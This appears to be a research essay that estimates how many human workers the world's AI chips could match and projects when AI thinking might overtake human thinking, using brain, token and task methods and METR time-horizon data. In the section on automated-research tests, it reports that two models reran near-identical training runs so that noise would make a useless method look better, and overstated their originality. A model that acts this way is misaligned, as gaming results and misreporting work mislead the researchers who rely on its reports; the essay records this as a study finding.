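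The task method estimates how many tokens a model uses to do a person's work. The evaluation group METR has timed skilled people on software tasks. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that took a person an hour, which scales to 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. That is 3 to 33 times the 240,000 tokens in the token method. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by these daily figures gives the equivalent of 2.4 to 24 million workers, but only on the kinds of task that GPT-5 can do.

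Epoch AI combined the token and task methods and estimated a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The interval is wide partly because Epoch AI didn't want to rely on a one-to-one exchange of tokens or on software tasks alone.

Epoch AI's own numbers imply that the brain method would give a figure about 60 times smaller than its median of 7 million, though the article says around 500 times smaller. A budget of 10²⁵ FLOP a day is 1.16 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, enough for 116,000 brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. A factor of 500 would require a median of more than 50 million. The article's subtitle mentions "tens of millions" of digital workers, so the 500 may be left over from an earlier version with a higher estimate.

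Even a factor of 60 overstates the gap, because the two estimates assume different working hours. The 116,000 brains run 24 hours a day, while a digital worker is equivalent to a person working eight. Converted to eight-hour days, the brain estimate rises to about 350,000 people that the chips could match, and the gap shrinks to a factor of 20.

### Workers per H100e

Dividing each result by OpenAI's 480,000 inference chips gives a per-chip rate that forecasters can apply to other quantities of chips. The table below converts everything to 40-hour weeks, which multiplies Epoch AI's number of digital workers by 1.4 because its calculation assumes they work seven days a week. The two right-hand columns apply the rates to the stock of chips at the end of 2025.

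| Method | FLOP/s for one person's thinking | Full-time workers per H100e | If all 16 million H100e ran models | If only the frontier labs' inference chips did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 16 million | 2.7 million |
| Tasks | 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 7–70 | 110 million to 1.1 billion | 19–190 million |
| Tasks and tokens combined | 5 × 10¹³ | 20 | 330 million | 55 million |
| Tokens | 4 × 10¹² | 230 | 3.7 billion | 620 million |

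The last column is closer to what the strongest models could have done at the time, because it leaves out chips that belonged to other companies or were used for training. It is based on the five largest labs' 6.1 million H100e and the assumption that all five used 44% for inference, as OpenAI did.

The second column shows why the methods disagree. GPT-5 needs only around 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s to produce text at the pace of human thought, about eight tokens a second. That is below Carlsmith's range. GPT-5 does far less arithmetic for each word because it has at most a few hundred billion active parameters, while the brain has hundreds of trillions of synapses. If both estimates are right, either the brain does a lot that is unrelated to producing words, or less thought goes into GPT-5's words.

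The task method suggests that some of the difference is real. GPT-5 has to write many more tokens than a person would think while doing the same work, and counting them raises the computation for one person's work to between 1.5 × 10¹³ and 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. This is in the lower half of Carlsmith's range. The agreement is encouraging but weak, because that range covers a factor of 10,000. Carlsmith's range is also for a brain that can do everything people do, while the METR tasks are all software tasks.

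These rates depend on the model and the type of chip. Per H100e, Nvidia's GB300 can serve about 3.2 times as many agents as an H200 (8 ÷ 2.53). According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, the B300 and GB300 alone provided 47% of the world's capacity for agents by mid-2026.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* provides growth rates for a rough correction. Inference capacity grew 4.6× while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×, so each H100e in the stock could on average run about 1.8 times (4.6/2.6) as many agents as a year earlier. If the model stays the same, applying the 2025 rates to later chips without this correction will undercount the workers. But developers also release more demanding models. 01.me expects them to put nearly all efficiency gains into better models until about 2028, which would keep the number of workers per chip flat.

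### Earlier and later counts

Early estimates of the possible AI workforce started from the chips used to train a model, since the same chips can later run copies of it. The researcher Tom Davidson estimated that the chips that trained GPT-4 could do about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At 10¹² FLOP per token, they would produce 3 million tokens a second. Davidson assumed that a person thinks at ten tokens a second, so the chips could run 300,000 copies at human speed. This is a version of the token method, with a slightly faster human pace than Epoch AI's eight tokens a second.

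In the forecast behind AI 2027, Dean expected a leading company to run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent model by the end of 2027, using 6% of its compute. Each copy would think at 500 words a second, which Dean calls 50 times human speed. This implies that a person thinks at ten words a second, so the copies would do as much thinking as 50 million people. Using Epoch AI's figure of 380 words a minute for human speed, they would match 79 million people. The totals differ because there is no standard figure for how fast people think.

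caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, a Substack post, used costs. In METR's tests, about $80 of AI use at customer prices replaced about 13 hours of human labour, or roughly $6 an hour. That fits with the $1 to $10 an hour that Denain and colleagues calculated for GPT-5. The post took $6 to be the price of half an hour on an H100, so one H100 could do the work of two experts at any moment, and the 4 million H100e that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2024 could do the work of 8 million.

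This estimate depends heavily on the price of chip time. An H100 has rented for $1.50 to $3 an hour elsewhere, and at those prices $6 buys two to four hours instead of half an hour. Each chip would then equal a quarter to half of an expert instead of two. The correct figure is probably in between, because the $6 includes the AI company's profit as well as the cost of the chips.

The post also compares its 8 million human equivalents with 1 billion knowledge workers and concludes that AI could add about 1% to the knowledge workforce. Adjusting for hours worked raises the figure to about 3%, because the 8 million work nonstop, while the 1 billion work the same total hours as 240 million people working around the clock.

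01.me estimated in March 2026 that the world's chips could support 6.8 million "digital employees", AI agents that work on their own for whole days. It assumed there were 6 million Nvidia H200s, with 60% of them running models. A server with eight of these chips would produce an average of 1,500 tokens a second, and each employee would need 100 tokens a second, so one server could support 15 employees.

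Correcting the chip count and the working hours makes the number much larger. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* had reported a far higher chip total in January, and 16 million chips would support 18 million employees. This calculation again assumes that they work nonstop, although 01.me describes them as having a 40-hour week. If they worked 40 hours a week, the same chips could support 76 million.

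01.me supports its result with estimates from AI companies' revenue (about 8 million employees) and from electricity (15.4 million). The revenue estimate divides revenue by the cost of a month of work at 100 tokens a second, so it can't be used to check that assumption. That rate is 12 times Epoch AI's estimate of the pace of human thought. It may still be reasonable for agents that write down all their reasoning, since the METR tasks imply a range of 28 to 280 tokens a second.

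01.me adds that an agent could produce 10 to 100 times as much code or text as a person. In desktop programs, where it has to click through menus, an agent needs 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as a person and is often slower. One conversion rate therefore can't cover all knowledge work.

In October 2026, Epoch AI published the largest recent estimates, by Li and Bye. High-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips companies can make, so Li and Bye use projected memory shipments for 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many GB300-class chips the world could produce. They then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once. An agent here is one continuous session of a top model, such as those behind the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex.

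They find that the chips could run 33 to 167 million agents at once. Running nonstop, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, 11 to 57 times as many. Those agents would match the hours of 8 billion full-time employees.

On the sales trend, chipmakers will sell about 118 million H100e over those three years. This allows a rough comparison with the other estimates.

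| Estimate | Full-time workers per H100e | How it defines a worker |
|---|---|---|
| caseymilkweed | 8 | $6 of AI use per hour of expert work |
| 01.me | 8 | 100 tokens a second |
| Li and Bye, top models | 1–6 | One agent session |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 | One agent session |

Li and Bye's headline number is far larger than the 7 million estimated a year earlier, but their rate for top models is lower than the 20 per H100e implied by the older estimate. The number is larger because it counts three years of the world's chip production instead of one company's inference chips. The rate is probably lower because agents keep long contexts in memory, which leaves room for fewer sessions on each chip. Li and Bye count only hours, but they note that agents can work much faster than people, so if one session did ten people's work, the rate for top models would be 10 to 60 per H100e.

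### Ten bits a second

The token method depends on the speed of human thought, and neuroscientists have measured something close to it. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed almost a century of experiments and concluded that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits a second. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

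Their simplest example is a fast typist copying a text at 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist processes about 10 bits a second. When typists copy random characters, they slow down sharply.

Movement doesn't seem to limit the rate. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, so he took in information at 12 bits a second. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in 18 bits a second. The full list of results varies around the headline number, from 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 39 for speech and 28 to 45 for reading.

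Epoch AI's 380 words a minute comes to 32 bits a second, assuming five characters a word and one bit a character. This is three times Zheng and Meister's typical figure of 10 bits a second but within their range for reading. If people thought at 10 bits a second, an eight-hour day would contain about 77,000 tokens instead of 240,000, and GPT-5's output would equal that of about 250 million workers instead of 80 million. A factor of three is small compared with the other uncertainties, so Epoch AI's figure for human speed is reasonable.

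It is less clear whether 10 bits a second measures thinking. Zheng and Meister count only choices that affect the result of a task, so they leave out how hard the typist hits a key and anything the typist thinks about without acting on it. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist there, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought the rate could be much higher if unconscious processes such as walking were included.

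Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that a person turning a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions a second, and that the measure leaves out the complicated sequence of movements each decision sets off. Jiang also considers it an open question whether people have a faster inner stream of plans and meanings that never shows in their behaviour.

Zheng and Meister think the apparent richness of experience is partly an illusion. People feel that they see a whole scene in sharp detail, yet they can recognise only a few letters on either side of the one they are looking at. But the eyes and other senses take in about a billion bits a second, 100 million times as much as behaviour uses, and the brain has to process them all to find the few that matter. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain would do the equivalent of 10¹⁴ FLOP for each bit of behaviour. GPT-5 does about 1.4 × 10¹¹ for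 each bit of text, counted in the same way. Most of the gap between the brain method and the token method arises because only the brain method includes this sensory processing.

Zheng and Meister's rule about what counts is harder to apply to AI, because agents reread their instructions and earlier work at nearly every step, and most token counts include this rereading. In August 2026, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, while people used 1.4 trillion. But Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of the agents' tokens came from stored prompts that the models had already processed. Without those, the agents used at most 1.1 trillion.

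Estimates of human-equivalent thinking depend heavily on whether they count all the tokens an AI agent processes or only those it writes. In an older METR test of AI research tasks, agents read about 29 million tokens and wrote about 500,000 in an average eight-hour run, according to figures quoted by caseymilkweed. If a person thinks the equivalent of 240,000 tokens in a working day, a forecaster who counts only written tokens would treat one of these agents as about two workers. A forecaster who divides all the tokens a company processes by 240,000 would treat the same agent as more than 120 workers.

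The task method avoids this problem if the forecaster counts the same kinds of token on both sides of the division, because the rereading then cancels out. Its estimate of 7 to 70 workers per H100e is therefore the best starting point for comparisons with paid work or knowledge work, though the lower rates from Li and Bye suggest it may be too high for agents that need long contexts. No one has a list of timed tasks that covers all human thought, so comparisons with everything people think still have to use the brain or token method, whose estimates differ by a factor of more than 200.

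## Projecting when AI thinking exceeds human thinking

A crossover date depends on three numbers: the amount of human thinking, the amount of AI thinking at some starting date, and the factor by which the AI amount grows each year. If that factor stays constant,

years to crossover = ln(human total ÷ AI total) ÷ ln(growth factor)

The formula comes from multiplying the AI total by the growth factor once a year until it equals the human total, then solving for the number of years. Any unit will do as long as both totals use it. To account for human population growth, the forecaster should first divide the AI growth factor by the population's growth factor. The examples below leave this step out because population growth of 1% a year delays their dates by three months at most.

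### Comparing brain speeds

The first example starts from the 16 million H100e that Epoch AI assumes were running at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, which matches Carlsmith's central estimate for a human brain. Each H100e therefore counts as one brain, and AI matches humanity when there is an H100e for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. That is 512 times the number running at the end of 2025. If the number triples each year, the gap closes in ln 512 ÷ ln 3 = 6.24 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 5.7 years, in September 2031.

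The table repeats this calculation for the low and high ends of Carlsmith's main range and for slower growth. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, and 2.5× is close to its recent pace.

| FLOP/s per brain | AI total at end of 2025 (brains) | Crossover at 2× | Crossover at 2.5× | Crossover at 3× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1.6 billion | 2028 | 2027 | 2027 |
| 10¹⁵ | 16 million | 2035 | 2032 | 2031 |
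| 10¹⁷ | 160,000 | 2041 | 2037 | 2035 |

Starting the projection from the 40 million H100e expected by the end of 2026 gives the same central date, October 2032, because the stock will have grown 2.5× during the year.

These dates assume that every AI chip runs at its peak speed all the time. If chips ran at 12% of their 8-bit peak, as OpenAI's seem to when running models, the central date would move from October 2032 to the spring of 2034. Using 8-bit instead of 16-bit peak speed doubles the AI total and makes the date nine months earlier, and counting only people's waking hours makes it five months earlier.

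The assumption of constant growth is harder to defend. If chips' energy efficiency keeps improving 1.4× a year, 8.2 billion H100e in October 2032 would need about 1,240 gigawatts, slightly more than the combined capacity of all US power stations. At 2× growth, the same capacity would arrive at the start of 2035 and need about half as much power, because chips would have had two more years to improve. If spending on chips stopped growing after 2027, falling chip prices would still bring total sales to 8.2 billion H100e in about 2037, before subtracting worn-out chips.

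### Comparing paid work

The second example uses the task-based rate and compares AI with the world's 3.5 billion paid workers. It also requires the share of chips used to run models (inference). Nobody has measured this share worldwide, so the example uses the 44% that Denain and colleagues estimated for OpenAI. That gives 7 million H100e for inference at the end of 2025. At 20 full-time workers per H100e, those chips could do the work of about 140 million people, or 4% of the paid workforce.

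| Full-time workers per H100e | AI total at end of 2025 | Crossover at 2× | Crossover at 2.5× | Crossover at 3× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 49 million | 2032 | 2030 | 2029 |
| 20 | 140 million | 2030 | 2029 | 2028 |
| 70 | 490 million | 2028 | 2028 | 2027 |

The central estimate is that AI thinking will exceed human thinking in mid-2029, about three years earlier than the estimate based on brain speeds. Comparing AI with the world's 1 billion knowledge workers instead would move the date to early 2028. Counting only the five leading labs' inference chips would move it to mid-2030, as would using the rate of 8 workers per H100e that both caseymilkweed and 01.me imply.

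This applies only to tasks the models can already do. On those tasks, AI could supply as many hours of work as the world's workers supply across all tasks.

Li and Bye's range of 140 to 700 million full-time employees, calculated from memory shipments through 2027, is a partly separate check. If every chip ran agents and capacity then grew 2.5× a year, AI working hours would match those of the paid workforce between late 2029 and mid-2031. If only 44% of the chips were used for inference, that would happen between late 2030 and mid-2032. But if the same chips ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, they could supply more than twice the paid workforce's hours by the end of 2027. Choosing a model that needs less computing per hour of work makes the date two and a half to four and a half years earlier.

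### What moves the date most

The next table gives the difference each input makes. Except in the two rows for growth, it assumes that AI grows 2.5× a year.

| Input | Range | Change in date |
|---|---|---|
| Brain speed | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10 years |
| Whose thinking counts | The world's researchers to everyone's waking thought | 8.4 years |
| Brain method or token method | 1 to 230 workers per H100e | 5.9 years |
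| Growth, with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain | 2× to 3× | 3.3 years |
| Task-based rate | 7 to 70 workers per H100e | 2.5 years |
| Growth, with 20 workers per H100e | 2× to 3× | 1.7 years |
| Share of chips on inference | 44% to 100% | 0.9 years |
| Chips running at end of 2025 | 12 to 20 million H100e | 0.6 years |

The chip count affects the projected date least, even though researchers have spent the most effort on it. Changing the definition of thinking can move that date by a decade.

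The growth factor matters more when the gap is large, because a small difference in growth compounds over more years. Assuming 3× annual growth instead of 2× changes the date by less than a year at 10¹³ FLOP/s per brain, but by almost six years at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

### When software efficiency belongs in the sum

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Whether a forecast should include these gains depends on what it measures. The brain comparison uses raw operations per second, which better software does not increase on a given chip, so multiplying the comparison's growth factor by a software gain would be a mistake.

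The task-based comparison counts work done. If a new model needs half the computation to fix a program, the same chips can fix twice as many programs, and the growth factor becomes

growth in AI work = growth in inference chips × growth in work per chip

Efficiency gains increase the number of AI workers per chip only if they come at the inference stage and developers use them to run more copies. A cheaper way to train a model saves its developer money but doesn't by itself let the finished model do more work per chip. If developers use all of an inference gain on models that think longer or do harder tasks, the number of workers per chip stays the same, though each worker becomes more capable.

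Some of the growth in work per chip comes from hardware, as in the 4.6× growth in agentic capacity that Li reports. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, the index behind that figure doesn't measure software maturity or the efficiency of particular models, so gains from either would add to the 4.6×.

### What falling prices measure

Prices are the most convenient evidence on software efficiency because companies publish them. Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that the price had fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, a 13-fold drop each year.

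*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well at 0.04 cents a question, roughly 700 times less.

How fast the price of reaching a given score falls depends on the task and on how long ago a model first reached that score. Prices fell 7–10× a year on game-based puzzles and 16–19× a year on mathematics. The price of a newly reached level of performance falls 75× a year at first and 4.7× a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins, which doesn't increase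 the amount of work a chip can do.

There are other reasons not to read 13× as software efficiency. Nils Lehr, commenting on their article, pointed out that investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* notes that developers may also tune models to well-known benchmarks, although this can't explain the whole fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower decline of 5–10× a year, and attributes it to cheaper hardware and economic forces as well as better algorithms. It also cites earlier estimates of 3.2× and 24.5× a year for two mathematics benchmarks.

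Multiplying the 2.5× growth in new chip capacity by 13× would count cheaper hardware twice, because both figures include the yearly 1.45× gain in computing per dollar. Dividing 13 by 1.45 leaves about 9×, which is still too high for software alone because it includes changes in profit margins.

The strongest challenge to the 13× figure is *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026), which matched 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models to benchmark scores. The posted price of an unchanged model fell by about 10% a year (0.10 in natural logarithms), while quality-adjusted prices fell by a factor of 2.1 a year (0.73 in natural logarithms). The two rates needn't agree, because Emberson and Roodman follow the cheapest model that can reach a given score, while Zhu follows prices across the market. But the gap between 13× and 2.1× is still very large for two measures of the same market.

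Zhu also finds that the price of a completed task has stopped falling, because reasoning models use more tokens, cancelling out the drop in price per token. The price per task is more relevant for counting work done, though it may still understate progress if buyers are now paying for better answers. Zhu's quality adjustment is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changes the ranking of models, but it moves the index by 0.49 a year, two thirds of the measured decline.

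The table adds different software gains to the central estimate for paid work, with 2.5× growth in chips.

| Yearly gain from software | Where the rate comes from | Growth in AI work | Crossover with paid work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Zhu's price per completed task | 2.5× | Mid-2029 |
| 1.4× | Zhu's quality-adjusted price, less cheaper chips | 3.5× | Mid-2028 |
| 3× | Estimated gain in training efficiency | 7.5× | August 2027 |
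| 9× | Epoch AI's 13×, less cheaper chips | 22× | January 2027 |

The 9× row puts the crossover next month. The world's paid workers put in about 7.3 trillion hours a year, and the AI industry's annualised revenue was about $345 billion in October. If AI were selling that many hours of work, customers would be paying about five cents an hour, compared with $1 to $10 for GPT-5 in 2025. The 9× row better describes how much GPT-5-level work the chips could do if nobody had moved on to better models. Customers have moved on, so a software gain of 1× to 3× seems more reasonable for forecasting the work AI actually does. That range puts the crossover between August 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for error in the other inputs.

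### MacAskill and Moorhouse on research

The best-known argument that includes software efficiency concerns research, a much smaller baseline than paid work. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could soon produce a century of technological progress in a decade. Their calculation of growth in AI research effort runs as follows:

1. The compute used to train leading models grows about 4.5× a year.
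2. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability by about 3× a year. Together, these two trends increase "effective training compute" by more than 10× a year.
3. A given level of ability also becomes about 10× cheaper to run each year. OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 in late 2022, and less than three years later a model with a better score on a broad knowledge test cost about $0.04.
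4. The compute available for inference grows about 2.5× a year.
5. Multiplying the last two rates, the number of AI researchers of fixed ability that could run at once grows 25× a year.
6. The number of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year. Growth of 25× is an increase of 2,400%, so AI research effort grows 600 times as fast.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use training compute only indirectly, to support the 10× in the third step, arguing that doubling effective training compute roughly halves the cost of running a model. In a footnote, however, they derive a weaker relationship for language models. A developer who cuts a model's parameters by a factor of X makes it X times cheaper to run, but should also cut the training data by X, so training becomes X² times cheaper. By that reasoning, 10× more effective training compute makes a model only about 3.2× cheaper to run, and the AI population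 grows 8× a year instead of 25×.

Their price evidence doesn't depend on this relationship, but it counts cheaper chips twice. Removing a hardware gain of 1.45× a year reduces the 25× to about 17×. Their main point holds under either correction, since even 8× a year is far faster than 4%.

They also leave out two things that would raise the rate. Anthropic has informally estimated that improvements made after pretraining, such as better tool use, add another 3× a year, which would bring the total to 75×. Developers can also use extra computation to run smarter models instead of more copies, which may be more valuable.

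#### What they mean by parity

Under one definition, AI and human research effort are at parity when AI contributes as much to research output as doubling the number of human researchers would. Parity depends on output, so counting working hours isn't enough to establish it. At 20 workers per H100e, AI could already supply 14 times the working hours of the world's 10 million researchers at the end of 2025, but it clearly wasn't doing 14 times as much research.

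Elsewhere, the paper describes parity as the point where AI systems can collectively do almost all of the cognitive work in research. This is a stricter test than doubling research output, because AI could double output by doing a few kinds of work extremely well while people did the rest.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades and possible well within one. They base this on benchmark progress rather than the 25× growth in numbers, which can't show when models will be good enough. Their evidence includes METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. They extrapolated that AI would be able to complete many month-long tasks within three to six years, or between 2028 and 2031. Progress has since been faster. In November 2026, METR reported that the doubling time was about 3.6 months and that public models had reached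 27-hour tasks. At that pace, they would reach month-long tasks, about 170 working hours, in the second half of 2027, though they would succeed only half the time.

#### After parity

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with AI equivalent to 100,000 expert researchers, which then overtakes all 10 million human researchers and finally all 8 billion people. If it grows 25× a year, the crossover formula gives 1.4 years to overtake the researchers and 3.5 years to overtake everyone, both counted from the start.

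The paper does not assume that research effort will keep growing 25× a year. In its conservative scenario for the decade after parity, training runs stop growing, efficiency improves 2.5× a year and inference compute doubles each year, so research effort grows 5× a year. The same two steps then take 2.9 and 7 years. The paper estimates that total research effort would only need to double each year to produce a century of progress in a decade.

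In their optimistic scenario, AI improves its own software fast enough to keep progress accelerating. They think this is about as likely as not once AI can do AI research.

All these figures assume that research effort rises in line with the number of AI researchers. This assumption is open to dispute. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises an argument by Phil Trammell that progress could instead be limited by how well millions of AI researchers can divide up their work and recombine the results.

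### Predictions that name a date

Ray Kurzweil made the most explicit prediction in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He estimated that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second, ten times Carlsmith's central figure, and rounded the world's population up to 10 billion, for a total of 10²⁶. Based on the long exponential growth in computation per dollar, he expected the world to be adding that much computing capacity each year by the early 2030s.

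Chipmakers sold AI chips with a combined speed of about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP/s in 2025. If yearly sales grew 2.5× a year, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP/s in about 2035. To reach that by 2032, they would have to grow 3.6× a year. Kurzweil counted computers of every kind, so counting only AI chips slightly understates his total. An error of a few years is small for a forecast made in 2005, long before anyone sold chips designed for language models.

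His prediction for 2045 is much more demanding. He expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he wrote. That means 10³⁵ calculations a second, which would require sales to grow 4.4× a year for twenty years. If sales grew 2.5× a year, they would fall short by a factor of more than 80,000.

Sam Altman gives the earliest date. He said at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. Outlook Business reports that he acknowledged he could be wrong but thought the possibility deserved serious consideration. He didn't define intellectual capacity or give a calculation. His evidence was how quickly AI had improved, from systems that struggled with school mathematics to ones that could do research.

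The token method comes closest to supporting Altman. Suppose that a token from a model is worth a token of human thought, that 44% of the world's AI chips run models as efficiently as OpenAI ran GPT-5, and that the stock grows 2.5× a year. AI would then produce as much thought as everyone in the world does while awake by November 2028. Altman would also be right, just barely, if intellectual capacity meant paid work on tasks that AI can already do and the stock grew 3× a year.

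His date is much harder to reach if human thinking is measured by the brain's computing speed. If matching one brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the stock of AI computing would have to grow 8× a year from the end of 2025 to meet his date. If the stock grows 2.5× a year, his date holds only if matching a brain takes no more than about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

Elon Musk said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that AI would probably be smarter than all of humanity collectively by 2030 or 2031, but he gave no calculation. If "smarter" means more raw computation and every AI chip runs at full speed, the central brain estimate with 3× growth gives September 2031, which matches his date. With 2.5× growth, the crossover would come ten months after his date. At realistic utilisation, it would not come until the start of 2033, even with 3× growth.

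## Judging what a crossover in quantity would show

The predictions for a crossover describe several different events. Four thresholds cover most of what people mean:

| Threshold | What has to happen | Central date at 2.5× growth |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | AI chips do more arithmetic than all human brains | October 2032 |
| Workload | AI does more hours' worth of work than the paid workforce, on tasks it can already do | Mid-2029 |
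| Range | AI matches people on every cognitive task | Unknown |
| Results | AI contributes more than people do to new knowledge and economic output | Unknown |

Chip counts can give dates only for the operations and workload thresholds. The range threshold depends on what models can do, and the results threshold also depends on how well the work of many models combines.

Suppose AI passes the results threshold in 2032. If matching a brain takes 10¹³ FLOP/s, the chips will have passed the operations threshold in 2027, and people will go on producing most of the results for another five years. If it takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the chips won't pass the operations threshold until 2037, five years after AI overtakes people in results. Only the estimate for the brain differs between the two cases.

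The results threshold can come before the quantity threshold because a model may need much less arithmetic than a brain to do the same job. The range and results thresholds can also come in either order. AI could contribute more than people by being extremely good at a few kinds of work, or it could match people at everything while chips were still too scarce for it to contribute much.

### The length of task a model can complete

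The most widely used evidence on capability is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to how long the professionals took. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent's fitted chance of success is 50%.

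In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which amounts to growth of 10× a year. The best public models have a 27-hour horizon, measured on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, which implies a doubling every 4.2 months since then, but METR changed its tasks in the meantime because the older ones could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

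A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do whatever a person can do in 27 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the test tasks have clear instructions and a clear measure of success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. The people METR times are also new to the task, so someone who already knew the project would often finish sooner. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

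Horizons measure how long a task AI can finish, which a count of workers misses. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. More chips let AI solve more one-hour problems in a day, but they don't by themselves let it finish a longer task.

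### Tests closer to real research

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models can carry out a whole research project. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. For comparison, they used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen this technique. Each model got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

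On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after correcting for gains outside the rules and for the method slowing down training. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better, and both overstated how original their work was.

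Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably read about the human technique during training. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding it but still fell short of the original, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle. Because this is one research problem with a small budget, it is weak evidence of how often models would succeed elsewhere. Owen and Bye also note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

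Other tests had similar results. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its index of general capability.

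Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with records of how AI companies use their own agents. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts based on METR's trend put these task lengths 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. An expert who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast as the people METR times, which explains some of the gap. The messiness of real work might explain the remaining factor of three or four.

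The gap looks smaller at 50% reliability. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, so their 50% horizon was probably two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The advantage of knowing the project could by itself explain a roughly tenfold difference. Either way, AI is still short of the range threshold, even in the kind of work it does best.

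### What a compute slowdown would do to capability

If growth in computing slows, the operations and workload thresholds move back by amounts that the crossover formula gives directly. The effect on capability is harder to calculate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model to estimate it. They start with two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

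rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, and A is a multiplier for how efficiently the training methods use it. F is whatever function turns their product into a time horizon. E is the compute spent on experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

After a while, the second equation makes A grow at λ/β times the rate of E. Better software is then a by-product of more computing. If training and experiments keep their shares of research compute, the two equations combine into one:

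growth rate of time horizon = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

Here e measures how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute when the methods stay the same, and the growth rates are natural logarithms of yearly growth factors. Whitfill and colleagues estimate e at 0.454, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. They cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, compute growth of 4× a year doubles the time horizon every 6.8 months, close to the seven months METR measured for 2019 to 2025. If compute grows 2× a year, the doubling time is 13.6 months.

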